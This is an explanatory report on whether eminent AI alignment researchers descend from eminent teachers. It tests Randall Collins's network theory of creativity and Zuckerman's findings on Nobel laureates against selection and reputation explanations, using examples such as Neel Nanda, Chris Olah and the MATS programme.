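# Teacher-student lineages in AI alignment research

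## Who does alignment research, and what counts as a teacher

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Researchers can often name who taught them. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. After his mathematics degree, he did a research internship with Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, as Filan recalled on his interview podcast, AXRP. Nanda then worked at the AI company Anthropic "under Chris Olah", as he writes in *About Me*. He has since mentored about 60 newcomers through the MATS programme.

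Sociologists of knowledge, above all Randall Collins, have found that eminent thinkers tend to have had eminent teachers. Does the same hold in alignment research, a field about a quarter of a century old in which several leading figures have no doctorate, and if so, is the teaching the reason? Nanda has only an undergraduate degree. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, he said with a laugh that the most important thing in his rise was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD". The interviewer estimated that he had mentored about 50 people by then, and thought that seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies. This record is evidence for his teaching only if we know how the same people would have done without him, and MATS had selected them from its applicants before he taught them.

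### The field and its groups

Definitions of "alignment" differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, gives a common one, that an AI's goals, values and behaviours should match what its creators or operators intended. Scientists cannot yet say what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. So, according to the agenda, much research deals only with behaviour and tries to ensure that "AI behaves as intended".

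Intention is only one possible target. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in also listing instructions, preferences, interests and values, and OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* separates "intent alignment" from broader work on values. The second half of the definition, finding out whether systems do what people intended, affects who belongs to the field, because a definition that covered only training methods would leave out Olah and Nanda, who mostly study models after training.

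Most of the teachers and students in the lineages below come from six groups. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but within about three years it had turned to the problem of aligning such systems. MIRI spent much of the 2010s on the underlying mathematics and now gives priority to warning the public and policymakers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, with affiliates at other universities. Its goal, according to its *About* page, is to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems".

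OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build leading AI models and employ people to make them safe. OpenAI's Alignment team works on getting increasingly capable systems to follow human intent reliably and remain controllable, according to OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment*. A different group, the seven-person "mission alignment" team, promoted the company's corporate mission until OpenAI broke it up in early 2026, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Google DeepMind's main group is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe as working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Anthropic's researchers work on interpretability, stress-testing the alignment of models, and scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems whose work they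 could not easily check unaided.

Unlike the others, MATS mainly trains newcomers. It pairs them with established researchers for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and many stay for another six to twelve months. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021, and three quarters of its alumni now work in the field, broadly defined.

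People often move among these groups. Johannes Treutlein went through MATS in 2022, mentored by Evan Hubinger, who was then at MIRI. He started a doctorate at CHAI and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Treutlein probably had several teachers, so looking for a single one may be the wrong approach for people like him.

### Which ties count

Doctoral supervision is the easiest tie to document. CHAI's *Our People* lists Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, as Filan's supervisor, which adds a generation above Nanda. It also lists three advisers for Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now a professor at MIT: Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. All three ties count because an outsider can't tell which adviser did the teaching. Appearing on the same page as a famous professor does not count, because some members of a research group never work closely together.

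Supervision at work also has to count as teaching, because much of the field's training happens there. How long it lasted is a poor guide on its own. Nanda stayed at Anthropic for only a few months, but 80,000 Hours reports that he thinks he learnt a lot there and that, when he took the job, he undervalued having Olah as a mentor.

Informal mentoring is harder to classify. Twelve weeks of research with a named mentor at MATS seems to count as sustained mentoring, but a few conversations do not. 80,000 Hours advised Nanda three times and helped him find an internship at Oxford, which may well have changed his life, but nobody there taught him to do research.

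In this report, a *teacher tie* is a documented relation of doctoral supervision, research supervision at work, or sustained mentoring, and it must have formed before the student's major work. A *lineage* is a chain of people in which each personally taught or mentored the next in research. Russell, Filan and Nanda form one lineage, and Olah, Nanda and Joseph Bloom form another. Nanda mentored Bloom at MATS. Bloom now heads model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute and has mentored newcomers himself.

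Co-authorship is a convenient substitute because publication records contain thousands of examples. A month after publishing a study that used co-authorship to identify mentors, AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan had to retract it (*Retraction Note*, 2020). They had treated junior and senior researchers as student and mentor if the two shared a discipline and an institution and had written a paper together with no more than 20 authors. Readers objected, and three independent experts agreed that co-authorship does not establish mentoring. The experts also said the study had not validated its measure of a mentor's quality, which was based on the senior researcher's citations and connections. AlShebli and her colleagues still hold that their findings about co-authorship are sound, but they no longer claim that those findings are about mentors.

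The problem is worse in alignment research, where author lists are long. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper that MATS features among its fellows' work, has 19 authors. It would have been within the 20-author limit, yet its authors form 171 pairs. A few of those pairs may be teacher and student, but the author list doesn't show which.

Reading, the remaining candidate, should not count as a teacher tie, although it does influence researchers, perhaps more than most supervisors do. Nanda had read about the dangers of AI for years before he met anyone who worked on them, and Yudkowsky's blog posts gave rise to LessWrong, a community blog that many in the field read. But if reading counted, a large part of the field would descend from Yudkowsky, and the claim that eminent researchers have eminent teachers could hardly turn out false. Keeping reading separate also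 lets us ask what personal contact adds to what is already in print.

The tie must come before the major work because a researcher who has just published something important will get offers from famous laboratories. A count that ignored dates would include the head of the laboratory as a teacher, even though the researcher no longer needed one. Nanda meets this requirement because his internships came first, then his tie to Olah, and then his own paper on interpretability, which a leading machine learning conference selected as a spotlight. Bloom is harder to classify. He maintained TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda had created, and wrote another library himself, so whether the tie came first depends on which work counts as major and when the two men began working together.

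Requiring documentary evidence also introduces a bias, because people are more likely to mention a famous supervisor in their biography than an obscure one. Any count based on biographies will therefore tend to overrepresent eminent teachers.

### Two ways of being eminent

An *eminent* researcher is one who ranks high on a stated measure, such as prizes, citations, space in histories of the field, or leadership of a major research team. Without a stated measure, eminence would depend on whom the person counting admires. All of these measures are noisy. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he came to run his team "by accident" when its lead stepped down a few months after he arrived. He added that in a small, fast-growing field, people can become senior very quickly for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

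A larger difficulty is that a teacher can be eminent in science generally but not in alignment research, or the reverse. Karthika Mohan, who came to CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher, did her doctorate under Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning. Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, did his under David Mumford, who holds the Fields Medal in mathematics. Neither teacher's reputation comes from alignment research. Olah, the reverse case, is a leading figure in alignment research with no university degree. Russell is eminent in both senses, so it is hard to use his students as evidence about either kind of eminence alone.

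The field's first generation could have had eminent teachers in only one of the two senses. MIRI took up the problem in the early 2000s, more than a decade before the term "alignment" arrived, and nobody who started then could have studied under a leading alignment researcher because there were none. The founders' lack of such teachers would not be evidence against Collins, since every new field begins that way. Counting teachers who are eminent in science at large would bias the result in Collins's favor. Professors at Berkeley are often eminent in computer science whether or not their students achieve anything, so CHAI's graduates would count as having eminent teachers partly because of where they studied. The fair comparison is between eminent researchers and less eminent ones who entered the field at about the same time and from similar places.

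### Three positions and where they part

The *lineage theory*, or transmission position, holds that eminent thinkers mostly descend from eminent teachers because personal contact passes on the ability to create. Its defenders say that a student working next to someone good might absorb confidence, for example, or *research taste*, meaning judgment about which problems, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing.

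A second position explains the same lineages by selection and reputation. Able students seek out eminent teachers, who can choose among them, and the teacher's name then helps the student get jobs, money and attention. MATS, for example, does a lot of sorting before any teaching starts. For its winter 2027 cohort, it gave applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, gave those who advanced on its experimental track standardised assessments of technical skill and research taste, and then had mentors rank the people they wanted. Applicants therefore have to show some of the taste that mentors are supposed to teach. Transmission may still occur, since a student can arrive with some taste and leave with much more, but the later success of MATS alumni is not by itself evidence of it.

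One alumnus, Dan Valentine, now at Anthropic, credits his mentor with long discussions of the research and good advice on its direction. He also mentions access to models and computing power, and introductions to future collaborators. His account could support both the view that mentors matter for what they teach and the view that they matter for their reputation.

The third position is that people can learn to do this work without an eminent teacher, from papers, public forums, open-source code, their peers and their own failed experiments. The usual example is Olah's career, the subject of an interview titled *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. The example is weaker than it looks because someone without a degree may still have had a teacher, as Nanda's case shows. Olah also says in the interview that unusual choices become much easier once a third party has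 validated you, which is closer to the reputation story.

The positions part on four questions.

| Question | Transmission | Selection with reputation | Learning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do eminent researchers have eminent teachers more often than comparable colleagues do? | Yes | Yes | No, or only slightly |
| Does the teacher cause the success? | Yes, by teaching | In part, by opening doors | Rarely |
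| What passes from teacher to student? | Skill, taste, confidence | Contacts, resources, a good name | Little that the student could not get elsewhere |
| Does it pay to stay close to the teacher's subject? | Not necessarily, since skill can move to a new subject | Yes, while the teacher's name carries weight there | No particular reason why it should |

Finding that the descent exists would count against the third position but not the other two, and most of what people say about famous lineages goes no further. Even proof that teachers cause their students' success would not settle the matter, because a teacher could do that just by writing persuasive letters of recommendation. Transmission also requires that the teacher pass on something the student could not have read. This is usually called *tacit knowledge*, skill or judgment that its holder can use and show but cannot fully put into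 words.

The question about staying close to the teacher is the most practical one, because a newcomer can act on the answer. Nanda began in ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer what a network has learned. Since mid-2024 he has grown more pessimistic about it and has moved towards whatever methods help with a given safety problem, including ones that don't involve looking inside the model. His students now have to decide how far to follow him.

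## The case that eminence passes from teacher to student

Randall Collins, an American sociologist, thinks that great teachers hand on a way of working at the centre of a field, and that students who keep repeating their teacher's ideas do not become famous. He reached this view after studying the careers of philosophers for some 25 years. If Collins is right, Nanda's students should work closely with Nanda for a while and then find something to disagree with him about. Collins had a teacher in the subject himself. Zócalo Public Square's *Mapping Big Thinkers and Their Ideas* reports that early in his career he worked with Joseph Ben-David, an Israeli professor who was studying the origins of modern science.

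### Collins's count of philosophers

The main statement of the theory is Collins's *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998). He traced about 3,000 philosophers and mathematicians from China, India, Japan, ancient Greece, the Islamic world and Europe. He sorted the philosophers into 136 major, 366 secondary and 2,152 minor figures by counting the pages that later histories of philosophy gave to each. According to *Een sociologie van de filosofie* (2001), a Dutch review of the book, the lists were short enough for Collins to chart everyone on them instead of sampling. He drew vertical ties from teacher to pupil and horizontal ties between friends, acquaintances and rivals.

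In *The Sociology of Philosophies*, Randall Collins finds that the higher a philosopher's rank, the closer their ties to chains of other eminent philosophers and to circles of contemporaries. The introduction lists some of the best-known chains. One runs from Brentano to Husserl to Heidegger, and from Heidegger to Gadamer, Marcuse and Arendt. Another runs from Parmenides to Socrates, Plato and Aristotle. Collins concludes that creativity is concentrated in such chains and not scattered at random among individuals. Some of the links are much better documented than others. Husserl attended Brentano's lectures in Vienna, but the evidence that Parmenides met Socrates comes from Plato's dialogues, and Plato may have invented the meeting.

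A list of famous chains proves little, because famous teachers have many pupils. Major figures make up about 5% of Collins's philosophers, so if everyone had drawn a teacher at random from the list, about one in twenty would have had a major one. But if each major philosopher taught ten times as many future philosophers as each of the others on the list, about 35% of pupils would have had a major teacher, even if teaching had no effect and success were random. The better evidence is that philosophers' ties to eminent people become closer as their rank rises, although some of that rise must come from better records, since historians have searched the lives of famous philosophers more thoroughly.

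A teacher's rank can also rise because of the student, and Collins gives two examples. Kant became the father of German idealism largely because Fichte, the only idealist who had met him, organised a movement that took up his ideas. In eleventh-century China, the brothers Cheng Hao and Cheng Yi did much the same for their teacher, Zhou Dunyi, whom later generations credited with founding Neo-Confucianism. When a study uses the same histories to rank both teachers and students, some eminent students will have eminent teachers because the students made them eminent. A count of alignment researchers should therefore rank teachers by their standing when they were teaching.

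Collins's argument allows for great philosophers who had no great teacher. He accepts that a few, such as Heraclitus, seem to have worked alone. He also agrees that most creative work is done alone, for many hours a day, but thinks that even then the thinker has colleagues and opponents in mind.

### From contact to a position of one's own

Many creative people had creative teachers, but they can't simply be imitating them, because their own work is new. Collins explains this in *Network of Creativity* (2021), an essay that sums up the book and extends it to composers. He argues that pupils acquire "not so much specific ideas as their way of positioning oneself" in the field.

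A student who sits in on a leading thinker's arguments first learns which of the field's questions are open, who holds which view and which views are losing ground. After a while, Collins says, the student associates ideas with the people who defend them, and knows automatically who would be an ally and who an enemy. Such people think faster than others do. Collins thinks this speed, which outsiders call intuition or genius, comes from experience near the centre of the field, and that nobody has it for a whole lifetime.

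Contact also produces *emotional energy*, Collins's term for the confidence and drive people gain from intense encounters with others in their field. He builds on earlier sociologists' work on ritual, especially Émile Durkheim's and Erving Goffman's. When people meet face to face and concentrate on the same thing, they come away caring more about it. In 1998 Collins argued that neither print nor email had made such meetings less necessary. A pupil who spends time with an ambitious teacher picks up the ambition and starts to believe their own ideas could be important too.

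This energy grows with success. Collins (2002), in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, describes young thinkers who get some early attention, work prodigiously and so get more of it. Others who start in equally good places go unnoticed, lose heart and gradually stop competing. He uses this to explain why students of the same teacher can have such different careers. It also means that confidence is partly a result of success, so a confident researcher with an eminent teacher may have got that confidence from good reviews rather than from the teacher.

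Finally, the pupil has to break away. Collins argues that a field can attend to only a few rival positions at a time, usually between three and six, a limit he calls the "law of small numbers". The teacher already holds one of these positions, and a pupil who defends it competes with the teacher and all the teacher's other pupils. Collins finds the sharpest breaks among students of famous teachers, who have much more to gain from rebelling than students of obscure ones. Aristotle's break with Plato is his classic case.

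It is less clear whether conflict itself makes a community creative. *The network science of philosophy*, a preprint covering thousands of philosophers from ancient India to 1980, found that a community's social structure predicted its creativity but that the overall amount of antagonism did not. The more creative communities became more integrated over time, as a few central thinkers connected separate groups. These results concern whole communities, so they don't show whether an individual student gains by breaking with a teacher.

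Most pupils of great teachers never establish a position of their own. Many apply the teacher's ideas to a special subject or explain them to others, though Collins notes that a commentator can become quite eminent by importing ideas from another country or discipline. Even ambition and good connections may not be enough. Schopenhauer had studied under Fichte and had sponsors in Goethe's circle, but when he lectured in Berlin in 1820, Hegel was lecturing there too and drew the audience. Schopenhauer became well known only in the 1850s, when idealism had gone out of fashion. So Collins can accept that most students of eminent alignment researchers will not become eminent. It would count against his theory if many eminent researchers had no eminent teacher.

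Herbert Blumer is an exception to the rule about breaking away, because he stayed loyal to his teacher, George Herbert Mead. He was Mead's teaching assistant at the University of Chicago when Mead died partway through a course of lectures. Blumer took over the course, named Mead's approach "symbolic interactionism" and turned it into a research programme for other sociologists, presenting his own contributions as Mead's. Collins explains that Mead was little known outside a local circle and, being dead, was no longer a rival. That seems plausible, though the explanation was made after the fact. It also suggests that loyalty might help a student whenever a teacher leaves no one leading a line of work, which a living teacher can do by moving to another subject. Nanda's turn away from ambitious interpretability may have created such an opening for a student who still believes in it.

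### Frege, Russell, Wittgenstein and Carnap

One of Collins's examples shows what he means by learning to position oneself. Gottlob Frege, a mathematician at Jena in Germany, invented much of modern logic in order to show that arithmetic follows from logic alone. Bertrand Russell and his former teacher Alfred North Whitehead also tried to show this, at Cambridge. Ludwig Wittgenstein visited Frege and then studied under Russell. Rudolf Carnap attended Frege's lectures as a student.

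Wittgenstein and Carnap became famous for projects different from Frege's. Wittgenstein used logical analysis to ask what language can express, and concluded, against his teachers Frege and Russell, that the propositions of logic say nothing about the world. Carnap applied logic to the sciences, trying to construct their concepts from elementary experiences, and later used it to dismiss much of metaphysics as meaningless.

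They shared a technique, which was to identify a subject's assumptions, change one and rebuild the subject from there. Collins traces it to the mathematicians who rejected Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, kept the rest of his geometry and worked out what followed. Russell and Whitehead tried to set out the assumptions of mathematics, and in Collins's account Wittgenstein then did something similar with philosophy. A student could learn this method from Frege or Russell while disagreeing with almost everything they believed.

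Opponents belong to the same network. Carnap and Martin Heidegger both studied under the philosopher Heinrich Rickert, and Carnap later used Heidegger's sentences as examples of meaningless metaphysics. Wittgenstein was also close to G. E. Moore at Cambridge, and Collins thinks Moore was the source of his interest in ordinary language. Collins holds that people who want to make a creative contribution need early contact with opponents as well as with eminent elders, because that is how they learn where new arguments are opening up. He goes so far as to write in the 1998 book that "Wittgenstein's personality was his network position", a line that *Een sociologie van de filosofie* quotes as a bold one.

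The example is good evidence of what the pupils learned from their teachers, but weaker evidence that they needed a teacher to learn it. Russell was never Frege's pupil. He knew Frege's work from print, and in 1902 he wrote to him about a contradiction that wrecked his system. Russell's reading of Frege did more to shape modern logic than most teaching has. Frege also wasn't eminent when he taught Carnap. His lectures drew a handful of students, and he owes much of his later fame to Russell, Wittgenstein and Carnap.

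### Composers, novelists and copied scores

Collins says that researchers have to check the pattern separately in each creative field. He finds that it holds for painters and mentions only in passing that novelists are an exception. The exception may matter more to his theory than his brief mention suggests, because novelists can study their predecessors' finished work in full without ever meeting them. People who learn from published papers and open-source code can do the same.

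Collins has studied composers in more detail. He ranked them by performances, recordings, piano scores and how much people had written about them, then searched their biographies for lessons, apprenticeships and friendships. He counted friendships and acquaintances only if they came early in the younger musician's career, before the major work. In the German-speaking countries he found a network of important composers that runs for eight generations, from Bach and Handel to Schoenberg and John Cage. Haydn, for instance, taught Beethoven. Beethoven's own pupils were mostly showy pianists and few were innovators, as Collins would expect of students who imitate.

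Many links in this network are indirect. Bach is linked to Mozart through two of Bach's sons, and Collins accepts other connections that pass through a minor figure. Allowing an extra step makes a chain much easier to find. If every musician knew ten others early in life, one step would reach ten people and two steps could reach a hundred. In a small field like alignment research, two steps might connect almost everybody, so a count there should include only direct teachers.

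The Russian composers of the nineteenth century are a partial exception. According to Collins, they had to teach themselves orchestral technique because Russia had no conservatories when they were young. Tchaikovsky and Rimsky-Korsakov became the first professors of composition at the Moscow and St Petersburg conservatories before they had written anything notable, and learned on the job. But Tchaikovsky had graduated from the St Petersburg conservatory in 1865, after studying composition under its founder, Anton Rubinstein, so Collins goes too far in saying that none of the great Russians attended one.

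The description fits Mussorgsky and Rimsky-Korsakov better, but they belonged to a circle around Balakirev, who coached the younger members. Rimsky-Korsakov later helped the others with orchestration and, after Mussorgsky died, reworked his opera *Boris Godunov*. A newcomer to a subject without established teachers can apparently make a lot of progress with a few talented friends. This is a problem for the lineage theory, but less of one for Collins, who has always given peers and rivals a large role alongside teachers.

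Wagner is a harder case. He came from a theatre family, at first had no direct contact with important musicians, and wrote unsuccessful early works. In Paris, around 1840, he met Meyerbeer, a successful composer of conventional operas, but Collins gives more weight to Wagner's paid work. He spent several years writing out orchestral parts for operas by composers such as Donizetti, whose style he disliked. In these conventional operas, the singer had the main part and the orchestra accompanied. Wagner learned in detail how they worked, then reversed this central principle by giving the musical themes to the orchestra.

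Collins calls this another way of acquiring a network link. But if copying a stranger's scores creates a link, so does reading a stranger's papers or modifying the code that came with them, and hardly any successful person could lack a lineage. Wagner is better counted as a real exception, because he learned how his rivals worked without a teacher, by handling their work closely for years.

### Nobel laureates who trained under laureates

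Collins's main evidence comes from philosophy, where disputes can go on for centuries. He thinks the modern natural sciences work differently, because researchers settle a controversy quickly and build on the result. Alignment research has some of both, with open arguments about what AI systems might do and experiments that other researchers can repeat, so it matters whether lineages also appear in the sciences.

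Nobel laureates have often trained under other laureates. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman studied the 92 laureates who had done their prize-winning research in the United States by 1972. Of these, 48 (52%) had worked under older laureates as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators. Hardly any scientists train under a laureate, so this share is far higher than one would expect for scientists in general. Other writers have since drawn family trees that link laureates over several generations. To know what the training added, we would also need to know how many people worked in the same laboratories and never won.

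Zuckerman herself attributed this pattern only partly to teaching, since masters and apprentices also chose each other. Future laureates were often good at finding outstanding scientists, including some who had not yet won their own prizes, and those scientists could pick from many applicants.

She also interviewed 41 laureates. Those who had trained under eminent scientists put little weight on the facts they had learned. Some recalled that other people in the laboratory knew more than the master. One had worked with Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. He said he had learned from Lawrence a way of working that got things done. Others had learned to recognise an important problem and a good solution, or had come to expect more of their own work after seeing what the master would accept.

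This is close to what Collins says about philosophers, but Zuckerman heard it from people who had been there, whereas Collins had to infer it from biographies. It is the best evidence in either study that eminent teachers pass on tacit knowledge, which a student would struggle to find in print and on which the transmission position depends. However, her witnesses were all winners recalling famous teachers many years later. People who learned the same habits in the same laboratories and then had undistinguished careers might have described their training in the same way.

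### Predictions for alignment research

Collins judges philosophers by whether later generations still discuss them. He ended his history at about 1935 because he thought it too early to rank anyone more recent. By that standard nobody in alignment research is eminent yet, and a defender of the theory could answer any unfavourable result by saying that it will take another sixty years to judge. The predictions below therefore use measures that are already available.

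1. Most leading alignment researchers had an eminent teacher before their major work, and they had one more often than comparable but less eminent colleagues. Zuckerman's 52% is a rough guide to what "most" should mean. If the two groups had eminent teachers at about the same rate, the prediction fails, however high that rate is.

2. The people who started the field had eminent teachers in neighbouring subjects. Collins points out that new fields often begin when researchers cross over from older ones, as physicists did in biochemistry. A founding generation without eminent teachers of any kind would count against him.

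3. Leading researchers spent at least several months working in person with someone who was already at the centre of the field they came from or the one they joined. If many of them learned mainly from papers, code and online discussion, then Wagner's route is a common one and Collins is wrong about the need to meet.

4. Among students of the same teacher, those who develop a distinct position become more eminent than those who continue the teacher's work. The prediction fails if the close followers do equally well.

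5. When students describe what they gained from an eminent teacher, they mostly mention confidence and ways of choosing and tackling problems. It would count against the theory if they mostly mentioned facts, introductions or access to computing power.

Collins predicts that the most successful students will break away from their teachers and leave the areas where their teacher's name helps them. This prediction most clearly distinguishes his account from explanations based on selection and reputation. It is also the prediction more likely to fail in a fast-moving experimental field, where a student may be able to build a career by extending a teacher's results.

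## The case for selection, reputation and learning without a teacher

Eminent teachers can have unusually successful students without having taught them anything useful. Suppose a field has 1,000 students, 100 of them highly able. Eminent teachers take 100 students, and 60 of these are highly able because the teachers can choose among many applicants. Whoever the teacher is, a highly able student has a 20% chance of becoming eminent, and any other student has a 1% chance.

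| Students of | Number | Highly able | Expected to become eminent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent teachers | 100 | 60 | 12.4 | 12.4% |
| Other teachers | 900 | 40 | 16.6 | 1.8% |

The eminent teachers' students become eminent almost seven times as often as other students. They make up a tenth of all students but 43% of those who become eminent. If those who become eminent later teach and choose their own students in the same way, a family tree will show lineages several generations long, even though the example assumes that teachers make no difference.

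The lack of a teaching effect shows up only when we compare students of equal ability. Highly able students succeed 20% of the time in both groups. Some studies of mentors try this by matching students on their early records, but a teacher who has interviewed applicants usually knows things about them that the records leave out.

Selection can explain only so much, because eminent teachers can take a limited number of students. If they had 20 places in this example and filled them all with highly able students, their students would still make up only 14% of the eminent. For selection alone to explain why 52% of Zuckerman's Nobel laureates had worked under older laureates, future laureates would have to be far more talented than their contemporaries, and the masters would have to be very good at spotting them early. This is possible, but it requires such good judgment that teaching or reputation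 probably contributed too.

### Names that open doors

A well-known teacher can help students in ways that have little to do with what they learn. In *cumulative advantage*, early recognition brings resources and attention, which lead to more recognition. The American sociologist Robert Merton described this in 1968 and called it the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. He drew on Zuckerman's interviews, in which laureates complained that scientists give too much credit to those already famous. This can hurt students, since readers may credit a joint paper to the famous co-author. But more people will read the paper, and the student's next employer will recognise the name on the reference letter.

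Such letters could matter a lot in university hiring. Korom (2019), in *The Prestige Elite in Sociology*, cites research showing that the top five American sociology departments hire about 90% of their people from the top 20 schools. Korom also found that the most-cited sociologists of the 1970s had typically taken their doctorates at Columbia, Harvard or Chicago. Sponsorship can also play a part in prizes and honours. In general, only members of a scientific academy can formally propose new members, and Nobel laureates may nominate candidates in their own field, so Zuckerman's masters could put forward their former apprentices.

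Korom nevertheless reads the earlier research as showing that powerful mentors play a limited part, and that the perceived quality of a scientist's work matters most. But a mentor's influence and perceived quality are hard to separate, because the people judging the work often know who trained the scientist.

The broadest evidence on whether researchers inherit their mentors' standing comes from *The academic Great Gatsby Curve* by Sun, Caccioli and colleagues (2023), who examined about 245,000 mentor-mentee pairs in 22 disciplines. All the pairs had stopped working together between 2000 and 2013. The study counted citations to papers the mentor published in the five years before the pair stopped working together and papers the mentee published in the five years after, then ranked everyone within their discipline. Mentees of highly cited mentors tended to be highly cited themselves, and the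 link grew stronger over the period. It was strongest for graduate students and weakest for research assistants and collaborators.

In countries where incomes are more unequal, children's incomes depend more on their parents'. Economists call this pattern the "Great Gatsby curve". Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern among disciplines. Mentees' ranks followed their mentors' more closely in disciplines where a few researchers received a larger share of the citations. The correlation between citation inequality and this inheritance of rank was 0.61, measured across disciplines rather than between mentors and their own mentees.

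Philosophy ranked near the top on both measures and microbiology near the bottom. Collins's main evidence therefore comes from a subject where standing now passes from teacher to student unusually strongly, and we should expect weaker lineages in many laboratory sciences.

Reputation explains the curve well. When a few people get most of the attention, a recommendation from one of them is worth more. But the published version of the study, quoted in the blog post *The “Academic Great Gatsby Curve” in Philosophy*, concedes that selection could explain it too. Successful mentors can be choosier about their mentees, so the ranks of the two would be correlated even if mentors had no effect. A reader of the post suggested another explanation, that students tend to work in their mentor's subfield and some subfields attract far more citations than others. The same would happen in alignment research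 if we ranked people by citations, because experiments on language models probably attract many more citations than mathematical work on ideal reasoning.

Two results fit the reputation explanation less well. The link between mentors and mentees was weaker at the most prestigious institutions, where one might expect famous sponsors to help most. Perhaps the university's name already provides much of the same benefit there. *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers* (Sun, Caccioli and Livan, 2023) compared academics who started their careers in the same year and found that their positions in the citation rankings had become less fixed over time. If early advantages accumulated, as much of the writing on the Matthew effect suggests, the positions should have become more fixed.

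### Founders, outsiders and Kierkegaard

Founders of a field must make progress without an expert in it to teach them, though Collins can answer that they bring training from older fields. A stronger version of the argument is that an eminent teacher mainly offers early access to the current debate, which people can now get elsewhere.

Collins's explanation of why self-taught thinkers rarely become great depends on this access. In Lundberg's account of it (*Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*, 2014), people at the edge of a network hear new ideas only after those at the centre have argued about them several times, so they arrive too late. That was a serious handicap when arguments spread by lecture and private letter. A newcomer to alignment research can read many arguments on public forums the day they appear, reply to them, and run the code behind a new paper. People inside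 the leading companies still see unpublished experiments first, but the gap is smaller than it was for a provincial philosopher in 1800.

Collins thinks a teacher provides emotional energy as well as access. In his theory, people generate this energy when they are physically together, have some barrier against outsiders, concentrate on the same thing, and share a mood. An online forum can supply all of these except physical presence. Self-taught researchers at MIRI and in interpretability are therefore useful test cases, especially any who did their early work mostly online.

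Collins's own history includes a period when outsiders did well. Fuller (2000), writing in *Social Epistemology*, reports that Collins describes late sixteenth-century Spain as Europe's first "knowledge society". Spain had 32 universities, and 3% of its men attended them, yet the great literature of the time, including the work of Cervantes, came from outside them. Fuller adds that Collins hints at a similar situation in the West today, where new ideas flourish in computer programming and science fiction. Alignment research partly fits this description, since some of its early arguments came from people without university posts. But outsiders can still have teachers, so the Spanish case is better evidence that people can do without a university than that they can do without a teacher.

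The Danish thinker Søren Kierkegaard is a harder case for Collins, who links him to the German philosopher Friedrich Schelling. In *Elias and the Sociology of Ideas*, the sociologist Thomas Krendl Gilbert (2016) disputes how much that link explains. He points out that Kierkegaard attended Schelling's lectures but found them very disappointing, and that no evidence suggests he tried to talk to Schelling. Many of the fragments that open Kierkegaard's first major work, *Either/Or*, began as notes he wrote in Copenhagen in his early twenties.

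Kierkegaard had stimulating company in Copenhagen. The critic Johan Ludvig Heiberg was trying to make Hegel popular there and arguing about him with Jakob Mynster, a churchman and a friend of Kierkegaard's father. But Collins counts only canonical philosophers as powerful contacts, and none of these Danes qualifies. Gilbert argues that Collins would have to say Kierkegaard's genius came from nowhere. Gilbert looks for its source in Danish society and an unusual childhood. Kierkegaard's father, a peasant's son who had become a merchant, brought Søren up in both the State Church and the Moravian Brotherhood, a separate religious group. The boy therefore knew the city's elite well without quite belonging to it.

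Kierkegaard is one exception and does not refute a theory about what usually happens, but his life suggests that a thinker may need lively company without needing eminent company. Counting only eminent contacts cannot distinguish between these two needs.

### What the histories leave out

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at Warwick, thinks Collins relies too heavily on the histories of philosophy he used for his rankings. Professional philosophers wrote them in the twentieth century, largely about people like themselves. Fuller calls the result "a mere mirror" of the profession, when sociology should provide something closer to an X-ray (*In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, 2000). Machiavelli, who worked on law and politics, hardly appears in Collins's book. Fuller also complains that Collins treats ethics as less adventurous than logic or metaphysics, although many great philosophers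 regarded ethics as the purpose of philosophy.

According to *Intellectual Networks*, an essay on his book, Collins answers the complaint about ranking by not really separating reputation from creativity. On this view the canon is the right place to look, because a great philosopher is one who shapes later thought. He has also argued that ideas matter to intellectuals for what they add to the field's debates, so appeal to a wider public is a poor guide to their importance there.

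This answer creates a problem for the lineage theory. If creativity is lasting reputation, then a teacher who makes a student famous by writing letters and organising conferences has made the student creative. Collins could no longer distinguish transmission from sponsorship, the distinction a newcomer choosing a mentor most needs. For alignment research, it seems better to measure eminence in several ways and see whether the results agree. Citations alone, for example, would undervalue influential forum posts.

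A more basic problem is that famous lives are better recorded. Lundberg reproduces Collins's figures for ancient Greek thought, which show how much this could matter. The eight most important philosophers had an average of 3.8 known ties to predecessors and contemporaries, the next 20 had 2.0, the 68 below them had 1.3, and the 237 minor figures had 0.7. If every philosopher had really had four such ties, and historians had recovered 95% of them for the top eight and about 18% for the minor figures, the averages for those two groups would match the ones Collins found. We know little about most minor Greek philosophers, so such a gap in the records is believable, although it probably does not account for the whole difference.

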